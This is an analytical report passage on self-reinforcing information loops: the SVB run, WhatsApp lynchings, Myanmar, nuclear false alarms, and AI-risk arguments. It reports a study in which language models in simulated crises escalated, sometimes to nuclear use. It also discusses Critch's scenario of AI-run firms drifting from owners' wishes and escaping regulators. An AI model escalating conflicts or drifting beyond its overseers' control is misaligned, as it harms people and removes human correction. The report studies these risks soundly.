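Deposit insurance did little for Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology start-ups and the venture capital firms that fund them. According to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, 94% of the bank's deposits were uninsured at the end of 2022, compared with an average of 41% at other large banks. SVB had tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of the new money into long-dated bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Its official capital ratio still looked better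 than its peers', at 12% against 10%. Barr (2023), the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, told the Senate in *Bank Oversight* that the rules let SVB leave some unrealised losses out of its capital. Supervisors had criticised the bank's handling of liquidity in late 2021 and of interest rates in 2022, but it had not fixed the problems.

On Wednesday 8 March 2023, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise new capital. SVB meant the sale to reassure people, but its customers took it as a sign of distress. They withdrew more than $40 billion on Thursday, and the bank expected to lose over $100 billion more on Friday. California's regulator closed it that morning. The St. Louis Fed's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* (2023) puts the withdrawals at 25% of deposits on the first day, with another 62%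 due to leave on the second. In the worst earlier run in its comparison, Continental Illinois lost 30% of its funding over ten days in 1984.

The high share of uninsured money probably mattered more than any single message. Suppose each customer who withdraws alerts ten others, and one in five of those with uninsured money then withdraws as well. If 41% of customers have uninsured money, each withdrawal leads to 0.82 more on average, a gain below 1, so the run dies out. If 94% do, the gain is 1.88 and the run grows, even though the rumour spreads no faster. This is only an illustration, because the real percentages refer to money, not customers.

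### How much Twitter contributed

AFP's *Social media frenzy fuels bank busting panic* (2023) quotes a congressman who called the run on Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) "the first Twitter fueled bank run". The timing of the tweets gives this some support. According to The Conversation, tweets that mentioned SVB's stock ticker jumped at about 9 a.m. on Thursday, and general discussion of the bank took off roughly two and a half hours later. This is consistent with investors noticing the trouble first and customers then reading about it. But Axios' *Twitter fueled run on Silicon Valley Bank, new paper finds* (2023) raises the question of whether the tweets merely reflected a run that was already happening.

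Cookson, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst*, tried to separate the effect of tweets on the run from tweets reacting to it. They measured how much people had tweeted about each bank before the crisis, since those tweets could not be a reaction to the run. Banks with high earlier exposure lost 4.3 percentage points more of their stock market value during the run. (A June 2023 draft put the difference at 6.6 points.) Exposure also predicted larger deposit outflows over the quarter when combined with the usual weaknesses, such as a large share of uninsured deposits. During the run, heavy Twitter attention to a bank in the previous four hours predicted further falls in its share price.

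In the latest version of the paper, attention amplified the risk, especially when people retweeted widely, but negative tweets did not. This makes sense if customers mainly want to know what other customers are about to do. A calm post such as "we have moved our payroll account" gives them a better reason to leave than an angry one about the bank's management.

A similar pattern appears in quieter times. *Risky Tweets in Quiet Times* (Gam, Liu and Xu, 2026) examined non-core deposits, the kind most likely to leave, at American banks from 2009 to 2022. At the third of banks that attracted the most tweets, these deposits responded 74% more strongly to poor profits than at the third that attracted the fewest. Core deposits showed no such difference, and neither did non-core deposits when profits were better than normal. Twitter attention thus seems to make customers more sensitive to weakness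 rather than make them flee healthy banks. Banks that attract many tweets may differ from others in ways the study did not measure, although the result held among banks with similar characteristics.

The best data on the withdrawals support the Twitter explanation less well. Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner (2024), in *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time*, used confidential records of payments between banks and found that 22 banks suffered a run that March. Only nine of the 30 banks whose shares fell by more than 20% were among them, so the share prices in the main Twitter study are a poor guide to what depositors did. A few very large depositors drove the runs, and there was almost no sign of a run by ordinary households. At Signature Bank, which also failed that weekend, the run consisted of only 1,600 withdrawals averaging $11.6 million, according to the St. Louis Fed, which is few enough for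 the depositors to organise by telephone.

SVB's customers also passed rumours around in private WhatsApp groups, and venture capital firms advised their companies to withdraw their money, none of which appears in a collection of tweets. The St. Louis Fed points out that large companies could already move money electronically in the late 1970s, and considers the close connections between depositors the most unusual feature of the recent runs. Those connections seem the better explanation of why SVB in particular collapsed. Twitter may have sped up the run by a few hours, but those hours could have mattered, because a bank still open on Friday evening would have had a weekend to look for a buyer.

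The run on SVB did not require anyone to want the bank to fail. The Federal Reserve describes the withdrawals as coordinated, so the investors who told companies to leave meant for them to withdraw their money, but they wanted to protect the companies' cash. The run fits the main reading of "without agents", but not the strictest, because a person decided on each withdrawal.

### What stopped the bank runs

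SVB's failure became an alarming signal about other banks. Cipriani and colleagues found that on the Friday, withdrawals from the banks under pressure were concentrated in the hours after regulators announced that SVB had failed. On Sunday 12 March the government guaranteed all deposits at SVB and Signature, and the Federal Reserve offered to lend against safe bonds at their face value, even if their market price had fallen. Yet 19 banks suffered runs the next day.

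Most of the banks that suffered runs survived by borrowing. Instead of selling bonds at a loss, which had started the trouble at SVB, they pledged them as security for loans, often raising more cash than they had lost. This let them meet a day or two of heavy withdrawals without a sale that would have frightened more customers. By the end of June, the average survivor had regained its lost deposits but was paying much higher interest. First Republic, which had lost more than half of its deposits, failed on 1 May.

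Historical evidence suggests that the same loop seldom brings down a sound bank. In *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) used language models to search old newspapers and found 3,984 runs on American banks between 1863 and 1934. Most did not end in failure. Among banks that suffered a run, 59% of the weakest tenth failed, while the strongest tenth seldom did. They also identified 53 runs that newspapers blamed on misinformation or confusion. Only about six of these (11%) ended in failure, all at weak or fraudulent banks. Runs of this kind did no significant damage to the local economy.

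This is strong evidence that false rumours rarely destroy healthy banks, but the banks of that period had more time. They could pile up cash where customers would see it, find a new investor or ask other banks for help. More than a quarter of those that survived a run had temporarily stopped paying out, often while somebody inspected their books. A bank that loses a quarter of its deposits in a day has to do all this in hours.

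Rumours of this kind are still common. In July 2026, a message impersonating Nigeria's Access Bank circulated on WhatsApp and social media, claiming that the bank was shutting down. Nairametrics' *Access Bank dismisses shutdown rumour, vows to track those behind it* (2026) reports that the bank denied the claim, said its services were running normally and promised legal action. Someone wrote the message on purpose, so the loop began with a deliberate actor, even if the people who forwarded it believed it.

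Hilary Allen, a specialist in financial technology, suggested to AFP that regulators need "circuit breakers" that can suspend withdrawals in a panic. The old suspensions are an encouraging precedent. However, an automatic rule would give customers a reason to withdraw their money before it took effect, just as China's share-trading limits gave investors a reason to sell early in 2016. The old suspensions probably worked better when the banks were also inspected, because customers then had new information when the banks reopened.

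### Rumours and mob killings in India

In May 2017, crowds in the Indian state of Jharkhand killed seven men after WhatsApp messages warned of gangs of child kidnappers. Similar attacks followed in other states. IndiaSpend, a data-journalism site, counted 33 deaths in 69 attacks over such rumours between January 2017 and early July 2018.

One popular video appeared to show a man on a motorcycle snatching a child from the street. It came from a child-safety campaign in Pakistan, and someone had cut off the ending, in which the man brings the child back.

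A killing in Karnataka in July 2018 shows how the loop can close within an hour or so. Mohammad Azam, a software engineer, was travelling with friends when one of them offered chocolates to some village children. Villagers took the men for kidnappers and confronted them. The men drove away, but the confrontation had set off WhatsApp messages that reached the next village before they did. A crowd gathered there in response, blocked the road and beat Azam to death. Footage of such attacks could also spread much further and look like proof that kidnappers were at large.

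Many of the people who forwarded the warnings presumably thought they were protecting children. The attackers intended violence against particular strangers, but nobody appears to have planned a nationwide series of killings. Whoever edited the video may have meant to deceive. In a 2019 study, Shakuntala Banaji, Ram Bhat and colleagues at the London School of Economics argued that prejudice against Muslims, Dalits and other groups explained what people forwarded better than an inability to recognise false messages did. If so, the rumours were partly a trigger for existing hostility, much as the bond sale was a trigger for existing weaknesses at SVB.

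Police arrested attackers, rescued some victims and issued warnings, and state governments sometimes shut down the internet. Correcting the rumours could be dangerous. In June 2018 a crowd in the state of Tripura killed a man the authorities had hired to tour villages with a loudspeaker and tell people the rumours were false.

WhatsApp could not read the encrypted messages, so it made them harder to forward. In July 2018 it began limiting users in India to forwarding a message to five chats at a time, and users elsewhere to 20. It extended the five-chat limit worldwide in January 2019. In April 2020 it lowered the limit to one chat at a time for messages that had already passed through a long chain of forwards.

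Suppose 3% of the people who read a rumour forward it, and each chat they choose contains ten people who have not seen it. The gain is 6 if they forward it to 20 chats, 1.5 if they forward it to five and 0.3 if they forward it to one. The limit of five would therefore slow this rumour without stopping it, while the limit of one would stop it unless people forwarded it repeatedly. In a 2019 simulation based on public WhatsApp groups in India, Brazil and Indonesia, Philipe de Freitas Melo and colleagues similarly found that forwarding limits could delay the spread considerably but did not block highly viral messages. The delay may still save lives if the police use the extra time to intervene.

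WhatsApp said that the limit of five cut forwarding by 25% worldwide, and that the limit of one cut the spread of highly forwarded messages by 70%. These figures measure messages, not attacks. Attacks over kidnapping rumours returned in several northern states in the summer of 2019, while the limit of five was in force. The limits plausibly prevented some killings, but there is no good estimate of how many.

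### Organised incitement in Myanmar

Soldiers acting under orders carried out much of the violence against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar, and did not need a rumour on Facebook to set them off. Grouping these attacks with India's killings, as discussions of social media and violence often do, is therefore misleading. In August 2017, after Rohingya militants attacked police posts, Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 people into Bangladesh. A fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council reported in 2018 that an estimate of up to 10,000 deaths was conservative, and called for senior generals to be investigated for genocide.

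The mission did find that Facebook, which most users in the country thought of as the internet, had been useful to people spreading hatred, and that the company had responded slowly and ineffectively. The people spreading hatred included military personnel who secretly ran popular Facebook pages, some apparently about pop stars and other celebrities, and used them to spread propaganda against the Rohingya, the New York Times reported in October 2018. In September 2017, military intelligence also spread warnings among Buddhists and Muslims that the other group was about to attack. According to the newspaper's sources, the aim was to make people feel that they needed the army's protection.

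Ranking by engagement may also have created a real feedback loop, if it rewarded hateful posts. Amnesty International argued in 2022 that Facebook's algorithms had actively amplified the incitement. This is credible given how such ranking works, but it is far less well established than the army's intentions. Nobody has measured how much hatred the ranking added or how many attacks resulted.

Facebook banned the army's commander-in-chief and several other people and organisations in August 2018, a year after the attacks began and long after most of the Rohingya had fled. It later accepted that it had not done enough to prevent people from using the platform to incite violence. Myanmar is by far the deadliest case here, but it is also the worst fit for a report on risk without a deliberate actor, because the army acted deliberately. Less amplification on Facebook might have reduced the harm,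 but the army could still have carried out attacks.

### False alarms in nuclear warning systems

Missile warning systems are designed to turn information into action quickly, because a missile can cross between the United States and Russia in about half an hour. On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air defence headquarters and other command centres showed a massive Soviet attack. Someone had let data from a test scenario into the live system. Fighter aircraft took off, and so did the president's airborne command post for nuclear war, without the president aboard. Within minutes, officers had checked the satellite and radar data directly and found no missiles.

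On 3 June 1980 the screens again showed an attack, but the number of missiles kept changing and differed between command centres. Bomber crews started their engines before officers concluded that the warning was false. The system continually sent test messages that reported zero missiles, and a faulty computer chip sometimes replaced a zero with a two. The fault came back three days later.

The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 happened at a worse time, less than four weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. A new satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported it to his superiors as a malfunction. He later explained that he did not expect a real attack to begin with only five missiles and did not trust the new system. Sunlight reflected from clouds had probably registered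 as rocket flames. Petrov's doubts kept the warning from going up the chain of command as real, though other people would still have had to decide before any Soviet missile was launched. Much of the story comes from Petrov himself.

Independent sensors explain part of this record. If two sensors each give one ten-minute false alarm a year, at random times, the alarms will overlap about once every 26,000 years. This calculation doesn't hold if one fault can affect both sensors, just as retries fail together when a single queue delays them all. In 1979 the same test data appeared on screens in several places, so the agreement between screens was not evidence of an attack. Officers had to check the sensors directly to find out whether the attack was real.

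Scott Sagan, a political scientist, was less reassured by the safeguards. For his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*, he searched military records and found accidents that official accounts had left out. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at an intruder on the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, the wrong bell rang, signaling nuclear-armed interceptors to take off. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway flashing his lights. Three days later, the crew of a radar station in New Jersey mistook a test tape for a missile from Cuba and reported that it was about to hit Florida.

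Sagan argued that added safeguards can create new ways to fail by making a system more complicated, and that organisations are bad at learning from mistakes they would like to hide. The 1962 test tape error supports him, because a similar error occurred 17 years later, and only then did the Air Force build a separate testing facility. Still, the record contains many false alarms and no launch, which is hard to explain by luck alone. It is reasonable to conclude that the checks work fairly well in peacetime, but there have been too few severe crises to judge how well they work in one.

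### How two sides' alerts could drive each other upward

These false alarms were not feedback loops, because starting bomber engines in Nebraska did not make the faulty chip report more missiles. Checking again could therefore reveal the error. Paul Bracken's 1983 book *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* describes a situation in which checking again makes things worse. Each superpower watched the other with sensors and spies that were closely linked to its own forces. If one side sent submarines to sea as a precaution, the other would notice and, unsure what it meant, take precautions too. The first side would then see real preparations for war that its own precaution had caused. Bracken compared this with the armies that mobilised against each other in 1914.

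Suppose each side answers any rise in the other's alert level with a rise 80% as large. The gain for a round trip is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, so the side that moved first ends up with about 2.8 times its original increase. If each side answers with 110% instead, the gain is 1.21 and alert levels keep rising. Other loops in information systems usually slow down when they reach a limit, such as a shortage of new listeners, but this loop reaches its limit when forces are ready to fire and their leaders believe the enemy may fire first.

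The few historical cases suggest a gain well below 1. In October 1962, American strategic bombers went to their highest alert ever, one step short of war. In October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war, the United States raised the alert level of its forces worldwide. As far as the public record shows, Soviet leaders did not respond with a comparable nuclear alert either time. They may have understood the danger, or their forces may have been too slow or too tightly controlled to do so. Unlike trading programs, leaders on both sides also had hours or days to think.

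Events in November 1983 came closer to Bracken's sequence. During a NATO exercise called Able Archer, in which staff practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons, Soviet forces in Eastern Europe armed some of their aircraft with nuclear bombs. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the head of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, saw signs of this activity and advised against raising the American alert in response. A secret 1990 review for the president, released in 2015, called his decision fortunate, though he had made it without knowing how worried the Soviets might be. This one officer's decision may have kept the two sides' alerts from escalating each other, but historians disagree about how much danger there was. Simon Miles has argued that Soviet leaders never seriously expected an attack.

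### Social media and automation in a nuclear crisis

Social media could add messages to this loop that come from neither side's sensors. *Three Tweets to Midnight*, edited by Harold Trinkunas, Herbert Lin and Benjamin Loehrke (2020), collects studies of the problem. Such a problem might begin with a false story like the one a website published in December 2016, in which an Israeli minister threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister believed the story and threatened Israel in return, writing on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel did not treat his threat as a reason to prepare for war. Its defence ministry answered that the story was false, and the exchange ended.

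On 13 January 2018 an emergency worker in Hawaii mistook a drill for a real attack and sent a missile warning to phones across the state. The authorities took 38 minutes to send a correction. Many people feared for their lives, but the American military already knew from its own sensors that no missile was coming. The mistake did not spread because military warnings were separate from public ones. Leaders are less protected from such mistakes, because they read the same news as everyone else and a frightened public may press them to act before officers have finished checking.

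Automation would affect the other half of the loop, the chance that someone acts. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested this in 2024 with language models in simulated crises. In each simulation, one model ran eight imaginary countries, which chose actions and then saw what the others had done. All five models tended to escalate, often in ways that were hard to predict, and sometimes built up arms against each other. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The models are now out of date and were not trained for diplomacy, so the results are weak evidence of how often a military system would do this. They do show that models can reproduce the loop Bracken described when no human is there to hesitate. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. That would preserve the last check, but software could still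 prepare the assessment a human relies on to decide.

Nuclear alerts come closest to global scale, because a war between large nuclear powers could kill far more than the ten million people in the usual threshold for a global catastrophe. The early steps of the loop have all happened: machines have reported attacks that did not exist, and crews have responded by preparing aircraft and launching some of them. No publicly known false alarm has led the other side to see those preparations and raise its own alert, which would have given the first side real evidence for its mistaken belief. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 ended within minutes, before an opponent had much to see. During a crisis, both sides would already be watching for signs of attack, so a false alarm would be less likely to end before the other side reacted.

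## Whether such loops could cause a global catastrophe

No feedback loop in an information system is known to have killed ten million people or done ten trillion dollars of damage. The claim that one could is based on argument, mostly from writers on AI risk. Anyone making this argument has to explain why people who saw the harm coming would not stop the loop.

### Why nobody might stop a harmful loop

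*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) uses a group walking to a restaurant as an example of a process that continues regardless of who fills each role. If one person wanders off, the others keep walking and that person catches up. The group also still arrives if people swap places at the front. Because the walkers have agreed on a destination, the example explains why a process persists better than it explains how one could cause harm that nobody wants.

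His main story fills that gap. Competing firms sell software that can do a manager's job, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with each other, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. They pay each other in digital currencies, so regulators can no longer trace the transactions. People get plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that the companies are harming anyone. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not.

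Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate themselves to keep up. In the version with banks, some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries follow or lose influence. The ending is always the same because the competitive pressure is the same. As Critch wrote all the versions, this illustrates his claim but is not evidence for it. The argument behind them runs roughly as follows:

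1. Companies that hand more decisions to AI systems outcompete those that hand over fewer.
2. Each company therefore hands over more, even if all of them would rather slow down together.
3. If one company, bank or regulator holds back, others take over its business or its role.
4. Unless they all reach an agreement, people lose control of production, and eventually of the resources they need to live.

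Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected to the ending in the comments. He argued that competition explains why the companies produce so much, but not why people stop receiving any of what they produce. If every AI system does what its owner wants, the companies work for their shareholders, who want to survive. An AI chief executive that saw oxygen running out would tell the board and put as much effort into securing air as into building factories. If it didn't, it would be failing to serve its owners, and the disaster would be a familiar case of AI systems with the wrong goals.

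Critch replied that a failed bargain is enough. In his scenario, a company's board and its AI chief executive at first meet regularly to check that the company is still doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to proceed without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will drift away from the board's wishes, but the board accepts this because its rivals are doing the same. Every board wants the others to stop, but they fail to reach an agreement.

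Part of the dispute is over what "aligned" means. Christiano considers a system clearly misaligned if it keeps its owner happy with each decision while drifting from what the owner really wants. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree, and points out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is nowhere near 1. The result is practically zero, but the comparison holds only if small errors multiply and nobody corrects them.

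Christiano and Critch also disagree about how much an actor loses by being cautious. Christiano thinks the loss is very small. If everyone else reinvests 99% of their income and he reinvests 95%, he estimates that his share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. (If wealth grows in proportion to the share reinvested, the fall would be nearer a third.) His model fits wealth that builds up slowly. Critch's worry is more convincing in markets where a small delay loses everything, as when a trading program loses a whole trade by being a thousandth of a second late.

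Governments might also step in. In the same discussion, Carl Shulman argued that the leading powers already regulate companies for reasons much less serious than extinction and are few enough to strike a bargain. Critch was less hopeful. He estimated at least a 10% chance that a race between cultures to give up control of their technology would end in human extinction this century, but gave no calculation.

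The internet's congestion rules are a modest precedent for cooperation, since a computer that did not follow them could have taken more capacity for itself. Including the rules in standard software probably helped, because users did not have to keep choosing to limit their own use.

A harmful loop may also continue because people depend on the system that runs it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an organisation can have the legal right and physical means to switch a system off but no workable substitute for it. Switching off one machine may achieve little if other machines and organisations keep the process going.

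Competition and dependence are good reasons to expect some harmful loops to persist after people have noticed them, but they do not show that such loops end in mass death. Mass death in Critch's story requires AI systems that stop serving their owners, as Christiano says, or owners who do not care. It also requires factories that consume what people need to survive, which social media feeds and trading programs do not do.

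### Small disruptions that add up

A loop might instead do its damage indirectly, by leaving a society less able to cope with the next shock. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the accumulative hypothesis. An existential catastrophe is one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, and the philosopher Toby Ord describes it as "a single decisive event". Kasirzadeh argues that a series of smaller harms could have the same result:

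1. AI systems cause many disruptions, each too small to threaten civilisation.
2. These disruptions interact, and wear down economies, governments and public trust faster than people can repair them.
3. A society weakened in this way can collapse after a shock that it would once have survived.
4. Modern societies are so closely connected that the collapse could be worldwide and permanent.
5. AI could therefore cause an existential catastrophe without any one system powerful enough to do it alone.

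Kasirzadeh divides the path to collapse into four stages. The first is a disturbance, such as an error in one AI model. The disturbance then spreads through links between systems, perhaps to other models trained on the same data. Next it grows, either because each system builds on the errors of the last or because the effects return to their source. Finally, the whole system crosses a tipping point and changes abruptly. A disturbance could go through all four stages without a feedback loop, since errors can accumulate along a chain that never returns to its start.

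Her "perfect storm" scenario shows how this might look in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. Fake videos have made rational public debate almost impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and criminals break into household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Markets crash and people riot. Distrust makes it harder to restore order, AI systems in hospitals and communication networks fail, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

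This scenario is a poor example of harm without a deliberate actor. Kasirzadeh calls the cyberattack orchestrated, and people in it also spread propaganda and engineer pathogens on purpose. Her hypothesis does not need an attack, because an accident could be the trigger. But a blackout cannot spread along power lines across an ocean, so an accident on this scale would need a common cause, such as the same faulty software in many control rooms.

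Kasirzadeh's view is closer to Ord's than it first appears. The collapse she describes also has a trigger, which Ord could call the decisive event. His definition of existential catastrophe leaves open how long the causes take to build up, and Kasirzadeh herself quotes him describing climate change as a gradual process. The two views differ more in what they imply people should watch. Concentrating on the most advanced AI projects makes sense if the danger is one superintelligent system, but if the danger builds up, somebody has to follow many industries at once.

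The weakest part of the argument is the claim that damage outpaces repair. Suppose a society starts with 100 points of resilience, disruptions remove 2 points each year, and the society repairs a tenth of the accumulated damage each year. The damage levels off at about 20 points. If the society repairs only a hundredth each year, it has no resilience left after about 70 years. The same disruptions can leave a society slightly weaker or destroy it, depending on a rate of repair that nobody has measured. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still have to model these feedbacks and check the models against data.

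She also considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed when it disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can spread quickly, but weaker evidence that it would be permanent, because the same connections also let countries send each other vaccines and money.

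### When institutions reinforce one another

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control without a collapse, even if no AI system ever sought power. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people's interests only because they needed people to take part. Companies that replace workers with AI can use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more replacement, which makes them richer still. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. AI may also give that state more influence over what citizens think, which makes it harder for them to organise.

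Such a loop can run away even if each link looks weak on its own. Suppose companies, governments and culture each respond to a change in either of the others with a change 60% as large. Between companies and governments alone, a disturbance shrinks to 36% of its size (0.6 × 0.6) with each round trip and soon dies out. But when all three are connected, every change causes two more, each 60% as large, so the total grows by 20% at every step. Someone who studied only companies and governments would wrongly conclude that the system was stable. If each response were 45% as large, the total would shrink by 10% at every step.

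This is a good reason to take the argument seriously, but it also shows how much the argument depends on numbers nobody has. Kulveit and colleagues say that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, which is worrying only if the responses are strong enough for the process to need stopping.

Sienicki and Sienicki treat permanent disempowerment as a separate outcome from extinction, one that could occur amid material prosperity. Disempowerment could ruin humanity's prospects without causing ten million deaths, so a threshold based on deaths would not include it.

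### Brakes, recovery and missing steps

People would probably resist long before they lost control. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. consider only feedback that makes matters worse, and describe societies that slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to organise for and against AI according to how they interpret it, which could slow, split or reverse the trends.

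The criticism is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose diagram of rising risk includes temporary recoveries. She also says a society's ability to correct itself shrinks as the damage builds up. She does not explain, however, why it would shrink before people acted, so Jedlička's main point stands. But resistance can also be dangerous. Jedlička himself thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives.

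Research on misinformation gives another reason for doubt. In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) reviewed behavioural studies and identified three common misperceptions: that the average person sees a lot of false and inflammatory content, that algorithms are largely responsible for this, and that social media is a primary cause of broader problems such as polarisation. Undark's *Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?* (2024) quotes their co-author, the economist David Rothschild, as saying that people who go to YouTube for baking videos and end up on Nazi websites are "very, very rare".

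Other researchers disagree, and Scientific American describes the academic debate as vigorous. It cites another commentary in Nature that calls online misinformation a "bigger threat to democracy" than people think. *Misinformed about misinformation* says that platforms have cut back the data they share with researchers, particularly in the Global South. Studies may therefore miss harm in countries where the police and the press are least able to contain it.

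A low average is also less reassuring about disasters than about elections. A mob needs only a few dozen people who believe a rumour, and a false missile warning can lead to disaster if only a handful of officers believe it. The Indian lynchings happened even though the vast majority of people who saw the rumours attacked nobody.

Still, those killings were far from a global catastrophe. Ten million deaths is roughly 300,000 times the 33 that IndiaSpend counted, and larger or more frequent mobs could not plausibly close that gap. A feed could cause mass death only through something that kills on a much greater scale, such as an army, a pathogen or a nuclear arsenal.

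Nobody appears to have worked out in detail how such loops could lead to a global catastrophe. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, notes a lack of concrete, step-by-step accounts of how AI systems could get from their current capabilities to a catastrophe. The paper sketches paths for six kinds of risk, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and gradual loss of control, but runaway feeds are not among the six.

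Sienicki and Sienicki ask for separate evidence at every step of such a story. In their example, a communications failure hampers emergency crews, whose delays prolong the failure. They add that people's responses can also dampen a disruption, and that a self-reinforcing loop may stay within bounds. The direction and strength of a loop have to be established for each system.

That is the right standard, and none of the arguments that such loops could cause a global catastrophe meets it yet. Critch does not estimate how strongly one company's automation pushes others to automate. Kasirzadeh describes a loop in which governments increase surveillance, citizens resist and governments respond with more surveillance, but does not estimate the loop's gain. Claims that safeguards will contain these loops must meet the same standard, since safeguards that share a communications network may fail together.

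Recovery needs its own evidence too. Sienicki and Sienicki write the probability of an existential outcome, E, as

P(E) = P(C)·(1 − Q) + P(E without C)

where C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused partly by AI, and Q is the chance that humanity avoids permanent loss if one happens. Suppose such a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and Q is 95%. The first part of the formula is then 0.5%, which means that 19 out of 20 such catastrophes would leave humanity with a future. The perfect storm belongs in this first part, and gradual disempowerment in the second. Grey and Segerie cite an argument that a collapse with no recovery at all is possible but extremely unlikely. This bears on existential risk only, because an event that killed ten million people would be a global catastrophe however well the survivors recovered.

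### Loops that make other catastrophes worse

Information loops could matter a great deal without killing many people directly, by making wars, pandemics or financial collapses more likely or more damaging. Arnscheidt and colleagues (2025) provide a framework for this idea in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, although they consider the whole global system and set a much higher threshold, the death of at least a tenth of humanity. They say early work in the field often equated risk with hazards, such as asteroids, and neglected how the world would respond to them. *Global systemic risk*, from CSER, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, adds that slow stresses can erode resilience and that small local shocks can cascade.

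Applied to information systems, the argument is that wars, pandemics and financial crises can pass the threshold for a global catastrophe, that their likelihood and damage depend partly on how people respond, and that information loops change those responses. Few people would dispute that such events can pass the threshold, but it is harder to say how much the loops change people's responses.

The closest thing to a quantitative estimate comes from finance. Meng and Chen estimated that similar AI models could make losses in rare market crashes 18% to 54% larger. If damage to the wider economy grew by the same proportion, a $7 trillion crisis would instead cost between $8.3 trillion and $10.8 trillion, which could put it above the $10 trillion threshold. But their estimate concerns asset prices, so the effect on the economy could be much smaller.

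In a pandemic, rumours about a vaccine might persuade people not to take it. If a disease would otherwise kill 20 million people and the rumours raised the toll by 5%, they would cause a million more deaths, about 30,000 times the number of lynching deaths that IndiaSpend counted. Researchers disagree about whether online rumours have an effect anywhere near this large.

War is the hardest case to test. Suppose the chance of a war that kills 100 million people is 1 in 200 each year, and false alarms that spread quickly online raise it by a tenth. That would add an average of 50,000 deaths a year. Yet the expected gap between such wars would shrink only from 200 years to 182, a difference too small to detect in any historical record. Researchers would have to study the intermediate steps instead, for instance by running exercises to test whether officials who see false reports online raise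 alert levels sooner.

Information loops could also reduce harm. Alarming posts may warn people about an outbreak before the authorities do, and a bank run may close a badly managed bank before it grows larger. Showing that these loops affect how people respond to a crisis is therefore not enough to show that they make a catastrophe more likely, because the effect might on balance be helpful.

The claim that a loop could contribute to a catastrophe is easy to defend, because almost anything that affects people's judgement, including tiredness and bad translation, makes war a little more likely. The claim is informative only if it includes how much a particular loop adds, and to which danger. Even so, it fits the historical record better than the claim that a loop could cause a catastrophe alone, since both the run on Silicon Valley Bank and the killings in India involved problems that existed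 before the loop.

### Responsibility for harm that nobody intends

The harm from a loop may not be deliberate even if a company designed the loop, received warnings about it and made money from it. This depends partly on whether the company would remove the harm if it could do so without losing anything. Facebook would presumably have been happy to replace the angry comments that followed its 2018 ranking change with the same number of friendly ones. By this test, the anger was a side effect that the company accepted but did not aim for.

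The answer changes if the harm is what produces the profit. A company that selected posts because they made people angry, knowing that angry people stay longer, would be using the anger to make money. It could not remove the anger and keep the benefit, so calling the anger unintended would be misleading. The two companies may look alike from outside, since both would show users the same posts. Internal documents about why staff chose a ranking are therefore important evidence.

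Chin cites a classification of AI risks by accountability that separates "diffusion of responsibility" from "willful indifference". A bank run is mostly a case of diffuse responsibility, because each of many depositors contributes a little. A company that carries on after clear warnings is closer to willful indifference. Grey and Segerie also list corporate indifference, in which companies accept known risks for profit, among the factors that worsen every kind of AI risk. Someone may therefore be to blame for a catastrophe even if nobody intended it.

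A company might reply that stopping alone would achieve nothing because a rival would take its users. Critch's argument makes this defence plausible for some loops, but he does not conclude that it excuses individual agents. He compares agent-based explanations and explanations based on competitive pressure to chemistry and biology, which describe the same body in different ways, and he wants people to work on both. The defence is also much stronger for a company that supports a rule binding all its rivals than for one that lobbies against such a rule.

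Arnscheidt and colleagues make a similar point about climate change. A small number of companies extract the fossil fuels behind most carbon dioxide emissions, the world economy makes this very profitable, and the demand comes from billions of people whose choices are limited. Describing this system does not excuse the companies. It is reasonable to hold people more responsible the more they knew, the more they gained and the more easily they could have changed the outcome.

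## How regulators define, measure and limit systemic risk

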